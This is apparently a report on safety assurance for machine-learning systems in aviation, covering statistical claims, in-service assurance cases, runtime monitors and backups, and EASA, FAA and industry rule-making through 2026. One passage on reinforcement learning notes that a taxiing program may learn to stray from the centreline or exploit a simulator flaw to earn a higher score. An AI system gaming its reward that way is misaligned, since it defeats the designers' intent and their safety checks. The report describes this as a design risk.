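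### Conservative claims

One response in the assurance literature is to use conservative methods such as Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors. Pai notes that less general methods could justify smaller samples. For example, a calculation based on the normal distribution would need about 6,800 images instead of 26,393. Neither method helps if the images are not independent or come from the wrong conditions.

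Conservative Bayesian inference starts from what engineers believe before the aircraft enters service and assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. Suppose evidence from development makes them 90% confident that a dangerous error occurs in at most 1 in a million taxi operations. The method assigns 90% probability to an error rate of exactly 1 in a million and the other 10% to whatever rates most weaken the safety claim.

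Confidence in a weaker claim, that errors occur in fewer than 1 operation in 100,000, rises from 90% to 99% after about 266,000 operations without an error. Without any prior belief, reaching 99% would take about 460,000. Confidence in the original claim of 1 in a million may never rise above 90%, because the true rate could be just over the limit and failure-free operation would hardly ever reveal it.

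This lets the developer use learning assurance and operating experience together without exaggerating either. It is difficult to justify the initial 90%, which is a judgement about how good the development evidence is. Denney and Pai mention the method but say they have yet to explore it. They accept that people may reasonably doubt numerical claims about very rare events, and suggest focusing more on whether the risk has risen or fallen than on its absolute value.

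### Updating the case in service

A traditional safety case describes the system at the time of approval, and a dynamic assurance case adds measurements from operation that show whether its claims still hold. Denney and Pai are particularly concerned about practical drift, in which operators gradually relax their precautions to improve performance. Because nothing bad happens, the changes seem safe even though the margin for error is shrinking.

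In their numerical example, the barrier that switches away from the learned perception works in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, or 75%. An airport that wants to clear its runway faster then lets the aircraft stray further before the switch. In the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by its original definition. Combining the two records gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The estimated frequency of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%.

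With both changes, the estimated probability of an overrun rises by half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but stays in the same official category. If the airport also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the original figure and above the approved limit. The main advantage of measuring barriers is that it can reveal such an increase before any aircraft leaves the runway. Barriers are used far more often than accidents happen, so a few dozen operations can provide evidence that would take years to gather from accident statistics.

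The example also shows how easily the counting can go wrong. To update the frequency of obscured markings, Denney and Pai reason that the markings must have been obscured on the four occasions when the barrier failed, yet they count the other six operations as successes for the barrier. If the markings were visible on those six, the barrier was not needed and had no chance to fail. The record would then be no successes in four attempts, and the combined estimate would be 67% instead of 71%.

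Small samples are also a problem. The paper sets a limit of two failures in ten operations for this barrier. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time, as it had before deployment, would exceed that limit in almost half of all sets of ten. An operator who investigated every breach would waste much of the effort, but raising the limit would delay the detection of real deterioration.

Researchers disagree about how often the argument itself should change. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes a method that generates a new version each time the software reconfigures itself. Asaadi and colleagues would update the argument at well-defined points between missions, because it exists mainly to convince people. During a mission, their taxiing monitor supplies a number that the aircraft can act on directly. Denney and colleagues similarly distinguish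 updates during missions from updates between them. They also suggest that if operation proves an argument wrong, the argument was never valid.

Denney and colleagues also propose rules for responding to the results. If a barrier performs worse than expected but the overall risk stays below the target, the operator can improve the barrier or accept the risk. If the risk exceeds the target, the operator should stop flying and redesign the system. A third pattern, relevant to unforeseen inputs, is a rising accident rate while every measured cause and barrier performs as expected. They take this as a sign that the design is incomplete, since something outside the diagram must be responsible. The operator can discover this only from accidents, or from near misses if the aircraft records them.

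## From guidance to draft rules and standards, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, engineers had ways to build a protective layer and to argue for it in a safety case, but EASA's objectives for it, SRM-01 and SRM-02, were still non-binding guidance. Over the next two years, regulators and standards bodies in Europe and the United States worked on firmer documents. They broadly agree that the usual evidence does not fully cover a learned model, but they differ over what should fill the gap.

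### The FAA, the UK military regulator and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency plans to start with low-risk uses and extend approval as experience grows. It also asks for more evidence when more is at stake, an approach it calls the safety continuum. The roadmap sets out general principles and has no counterpart to SRM-01 or SRM-02. One principle is that engineers should not treat AI as a person, which counts against the 2019 proposals to license an AI agent like a pilot.

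The FAA's older guidance for small aeroplanes shows how much the continuum can change the requirements. For a light single-engined aeroplane like the Cessna 182 that flew in Florida, the agency accepts a Hazardous failure once in 100,000 flight hours and software at Level C. The permitted failure rate is a hundred times that for large aircraft, and the software assurance level is one lower. These looser limits make approval more practicable without reducing the uncertainty about the network. The regulator tolerates more of that uncertainty when few people are aboard.

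The UK Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, takes the view in its notice RN 2025/04 that prescriptive rules cannot yet resolve the gaps in evidence "without architectural mitigation". Architectural mitigation is protection that comes from how engineers arrange the system, such as a monitor with a separate backup. Under SRM-01, EASA lets the developer judge whether the evidence is good enough to do without such protection, whereas the British position implies that, for now, it is not. The British approach is simpler to apply, although a developer still has to work out how much protection is enough.

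Industry has concentrated on the evidence itself. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and the engineering society SAE International formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) lists the committee's first two publications as a statement of concerns from 2021 and a taxonomy from 2024. The committee's main project is a standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

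The draft standard uses the machine-learning constituent as its unit of assurance, as EASA does. An out-of-distribution detector inside the constituent's boundary is part of the learned function, and its test results help to show that the function works. A monitor outside the boundary can count as independent protection, but the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft system then have to specify and justify it. A developer could therefore meet all the standard's requirements for the constituent and still need a separate argument for the monitor and backup.

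EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025, when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether ED-324 has been published since. Until a regulator accepts a published standard, each developer must agree its methods with the regulator case by case.

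### EASA's first draft rules

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The notice is a consultation draft, so it is not binding. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover all types of aviation equipment and organisation.

The draft responds to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. These requirements apply to aircraft manufacturers only indirectly. Article 108 amends aviation's main safety law, the Basic Regulation, so that officials writing rules for AI safety components must take the requirements into account. EASA then has to express them in terms that fit aircraft certification.

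Article 9 of the Act requires developers to remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks they cannot remove, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 15 allows them to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The Act therefore recognises protective layers, but does not require them to be independent of the model or specify how well they must work.

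It is unconfirmed whether EASA's draft keeps safety risk mitigation as a separate requirement, or how any such requirement is worded. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade magazine article on the draft, lists safety risk mitigation among the framework's main elements, along with technical robustness, explainability and human oversight. But EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities groups the framework into four themes: AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics. It places performance monitoring under AI assurance, and alerting, override and recovery under human oversight.

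The grouping could matter because a developer might meet separate objectives for monitoring and recovery without showing that the two work together quickly enough. The drone in the earlier example overshot its fence even though its monitor and brakes both worked. A separate requirement for the complete protective layer would make someone responsible for the timing.

EASA carries over two limits from its guidance. The agency told Halldale that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change. These limits protect against gaps in the evidence without requiring anyone to measure those gaps, since a function whose failure has minor effects can do little harm however often it fails.

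In the September paper, EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools, such as a program that an approved organisation uses to check maintenance records. A tool may need no qualification, the formal demonstration that people can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, it needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A full check is more practical here than at runtime, because an engineer on the ground has hours to check a list of cracked parts, whereas a runtime monitor has a fraction of a second and usually checks only some properties of the output.

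### Reactions and the second notice

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is wary of the draft. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against rules that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions.

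That last objection challenges the basis of AI safety risk mitigation, which lets supervision of a model's behaviour make up for an incomplete understanding of it. The pilots' association seems to reject this approach for safety-critical functions. In its view, a monitor and backup would be an extra precaution around a model that people already understand, and could not make an opaque one acceptable. Pilots have a professional interest in remaining in charge, but the association is right to worry that a system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop giving answers, or may invent one without telling the user.

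CAE, which trains pilots and makes flight simulators, gave the magazine a more favourable account. Its regulatory team describes requirements meant to apply to any technology. They include a risk assessment, covering both traditional failures and hazards specific to AI, that the organisation must complete before applying for authorisation and then keep up to date. These statements to the magazine are not formal consultation responses. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its replies when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on the agency's plans on 10 September.

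A second notice will connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026, but according to Ryan it was still to come in September. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the work, lists seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those for aircraft design, pilot licensing, drones, air traffic control and aerodromes. It divides the work into general rules, general methods of compliance, changes for the areas that Article 108 names, and changes for all other areas.

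The second notice will be very important for protective layers because the safe response depends on the setting. A taxiing aircraft can brake, and an air traffic controller can go back to working without a prediction tool, but an aircraft on approach needs enough height and fuel to go around. A general requirement for mitigation cannot specify these responses, so it will have little practical effect until the rules for each area specify them.

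Nine days after EASA published its draft, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the laws behind it, the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reported that month that it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Those dates do not determine when EASA's rules will apply, because the Act applies to aircraft through aviation law and EASA has its own timetable.

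### The first likely approvals

Manufacturers once expected the first approvals of pilot-assistance systems in 2025, but no approval of an aircraft system under the new approach has yet been confirmed. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* names two likely candidates, traffic detection and a runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which warns the crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. According to a background note accompanying CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic detector might gain approval early in 2026.

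Neither candidate's developer has publicly described the mitigation it will use. Both functions normally advise a pilot, so the pilot is the most obvious protection. A pilot who receives no overrun warning can still see the runway and brake, and one whose traffic display fails can look outside for other aircraft.

An overrun warning that uses a network to estimate tyre grip could also have a conventional backup. An aircraft that touches down at 60 metres per second and slows by 2.5 metres per second every second needs 720 metres to stop. If the network's grip estimate is uncertain, conventional software could assume that the aircraft slows by only 1.5 metres per second every second and calculate a stopping distance of 1,200 metres. Groß and colleagues proposed this method, called value overriding, for road vehicles. With 1,000 metres of runway left, the backup would produce a warning even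 if the surface were dry and the aircraft could easily stop. The backup is safe only if an unnecessary warning does not lead the crew into a worse decision, such as trying to take off again with too little runway.

Systems with more authority may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. Even if those dates are right, designers need to know well in advance what will replace the pilot, because the choice affects an aircraft's sensors, controls and landing sites.

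### Proposed Issue 03

EASA addressed these more advanced systems in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 automation. Like the earlier issues, it informs future rules but does not bind developers. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under the 2023 roadmap.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its parameters to earn a higher score. Developers have no labelled examples of the right action to check it against. A developer might reward a taxiing program for reaching the gate quickly and penalise it for straying from the centreline. If the penalty is too small, the program may learn to leave the centreline to save time. It may also learn to rely on a mistake in the simulator, such as brakes that always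 grip. A developer who runs 3,000 simulated taxi operations without an accident can claim, with 95% confidence, an accident rate below about 1 in 1,000, but only for the simulated airport and brakes.

Monitors suit this kind of AI better than they suit perception, because the program chooses steering and braking commands, and Sha and colleagues designed the Simplex architecture for that sort of controller. The industry standard, ED-324, will take longer to address reinforcement learning. EUROCAE aims to complete an analysis of what the standard lacks for the technique by June 2027.

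Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online essay about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains why EASA treats it differently from conventional rule-based software. In conventional software, a programmer writes out steps that a reviewer can trace. In a symbolic system, a reasoning engine combines the rules. A reviewer can read all 200 rules in a small system, but those rules form 1.3 million groups of three, and some groups may produce a conclusion nobody intended. More training images would not help, because the missing evidence concerns how the rules interact and whether any are absent.

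### A new role for safety risk mitigation

In its 2024 guidance, EASA wrote that the AI safety risk mitigation building block was solely for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the block now deals with the dangers of advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight, but this account remains second-hand. EASA's earlier slides on the planned third issue contain a separate mitigation entry for Level 3B, which is consistent with the change but does not confirm its wording.

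If the essay is right, EASA has changed the main reason for adding protection. In 2024, the reason was gaps in the evidence about the model, whereas at Level 3 it would be the absence of a person who could take over. A system can have either problem without the other. A conventional program with complete evidence might fly without a pilot, and a landing aid with weak evidence might advise an attentive crew. Unless the new text covers both problems, the landing aid could lose the objective written for it, and its developer would have to find an equivalent requirement elsewhere in the framework.

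Existing designs depend on the crew. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes Boeing's automatic taxiing project, in which the flight crew monitors the aircraft and can disconnect the system. The crew therefore notices faults, decides what to do and takes the controls. An aircraft without a crew needs something else to do all three jobs, and disconnecting the automation is not a safe response by itself because nobody is there to steer.

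Cima and colleagues rate a traffic detector's reported failure during a conflict as Minor with a pilot and Hazardous under full autonomy. If a monitor correctly shuts down a faulty detector once in 1,000 hours, and another aircraft is on a collision course during one shutdown in 1,000, the two would coincide about once in a million hours. That is ten times the usual limit for a Hazardous failure, even though the monitor has worked perfectly. To meet that limit, a backup detector would have to handle at least nine in ten of these cases.

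### When the supervisor is somewhere else

At Level 3A, which the essay calls remote oversight, a person remains available but steps in only after an alert. Whether this can replace a pilot on board depends largely on the supervisor having time to notice the alert, work out what the aircraft is doing, choose a response and send a command over a radio link.

The automatic taxiing example shows the effect. Suppose the aircraft can rely on detecting an obstacle 80 metres ahead, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. If the complete response takes t seconds, the highest safe speed v is the one at which

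tv + v²/4 = 80

The response times below are invented.

| Who starts the braking | Response time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic backup on the aircraft | 1 second | 31 knots |
| Attentive pilot on board | 3 seconds | 25 knots |
| Remote supervisor already watching | 8 seconds | 16 knots |
| Remote supervisor busy with another task | 15 seconds | 10 knots |

A designer would therefore have the aircraft brake automatically and leave the supervisor to decide what happens next. A remote supervisor can help an aircraft that is already in a safe state, but is poorly placed to get it there. The aircraft must also stay safe on its own if the radio link fails, until somebody restores the link.

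A person supervising several aircraft may also be needed by more than one at once. Suppose one person watches ten aircraft, each of which needs help for five minutes in every ten flight hours on average. If the problems are independent, there is about a 7% chance that one of the other nine will need help while the supervisor is dealing with the first. If fog covers an airport, several may need help at the same time. Protections that seemed separate then share a weakness, because they depend on the same person. In its September paper, EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

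### When nobody can step in

At Level 3B, no human takes part in the operation. During an early consultation, EASA specialist Guillaume Soudain said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that people would always have to oversee the design at every level. He also expected Level 3B to require extremely powerful safety and security analyses.

Oversight of the design cannot stop an aircraft from making a mistake in flight. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 addresses this through delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" would emulate a watchful human. This account is also second-hand, and the details would determine whether the system is a new form of protection or another name for a monitor and backup.

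The easiest form of delegated oversight to certify would check simple physical limits, such as the aircraft's distance from terrain. But a human pilot also notices a runway covered in sheeting, or realises that the system has mistaken a taxiway for the runway. An oversight system that could do this would need its own perception, probably from another learned model. Delegated oversight could therefore bring back the independent AI agent that EASA dropped from its list of means in 2021, along with the question of what would check that agent.

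The AI Act also poses a legal difficulty. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that natural persons (human beings) can effectively oversee them during use. The essay presents delegated oversight as a way to satisfy Article 14, but a machine that emulates a supervisor is not a natural person. EASA may have more room than other regulators because Article 108 only obliges aviation rule-makers to take the requirement into account. It could argue that people oversee the operation by setting its limits and reviewing its records, although that would be a much looser meaning of oversight than being able to intervene during a flight.

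The oversight system must also have somewhere safe to send the aircraft. An electric air taxi with no pilot cannot hover indefinitely. If it cruises at 50 metres per second and keeps five minutes of energy in reserve, it can reach a landing site 15 kilometres away in still air, or 10.5 kilometres away against a headwind of 15 metres per second. To meet ASTM's coverage condition over a whole route, the operator would have to plan the route so that a usable site was always within reach, and the backup would have to find that site without relying on the function that had just failed.

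Eding Yi, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), asks how an air taxi would have the authority to choose a new route if circumstances changed in flight. If it had to land, the nearest open space might be an empty car park or a crowded sports field. A pilot would choose where to land and be accountable for the choice. Without a pilot, either the designer must set the priorities beforehand or the oversight system must weigh the danger to passengers against the danger to people below, which a monitor that only detects faults would not do.

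### Credit for a net safety benefit

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that proposed Issue 03 could also lower the required assurance level by one for a system that makes operations safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures or go below a set minimum, and a dedicated board at the agency would judge each case. As with delegated oversight, the only available account of the proposal is second-hand.

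There is a good argument for such credit. Safety assessments traditionally cover what happens when a system fails, and leave out the accidents it prevents when it works. Suppose that, without a warning aid, one type of accident happens once in a million flights. The aid prevents 60% of these accidents but causes a new one in every five million flights. The overall rate falls from 1 to 0.6 accidents per million flights. Refusing to approve the aid because of the accidents it causes would lead to more deaths.

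Proving the benefit is harder. A developer who relied on the accident record alone would need three million accident-free flights to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below the original one in a million. At the true rate of 0.6 per million, the chance of completing those flights without an accident would be only about 17%, so a useful aid would probably fail the test.

The essay mentions shadow operations, in which the system runs on real flights without influencing them, as a source of service experience. Engineers could count how often the system would have warned a crew before a known incident and how often it would have given a false warning. These counts provide useful evidence much sooner than accident statistics do, but they cannot show whether pilots would have acted on the warnings, or whether they would gradually pay less attention because they had the aid.

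The size of the credit depends on the minimum EASA sets. A reduction from Level B to Level C could allow a learned landing aid that EASA's current limit excludes. The 2026 draft would then affect which systems developers can build, as well as how much paperwork they need.

It is also unclear whether a developer could combine this credit with credit for a protective layer. Suppose the aid is beneficial only because a monitor suppresses most of its false warnings. The one-level reduction then already depends on the monitor, so using the monitor again to justify weaker evidence about the network would count the same protection twice. Fenn and colleagues describe a rule against such double counting for assurance levels in current practice, and the same reasoning applies here.

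In its September 2026 paper, EASA recognises that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These positions are compatible if the expectations concern the number of accidents, but conflict if they concern how thoroughly engineers must check each function, because a lower assurance level means less checking.
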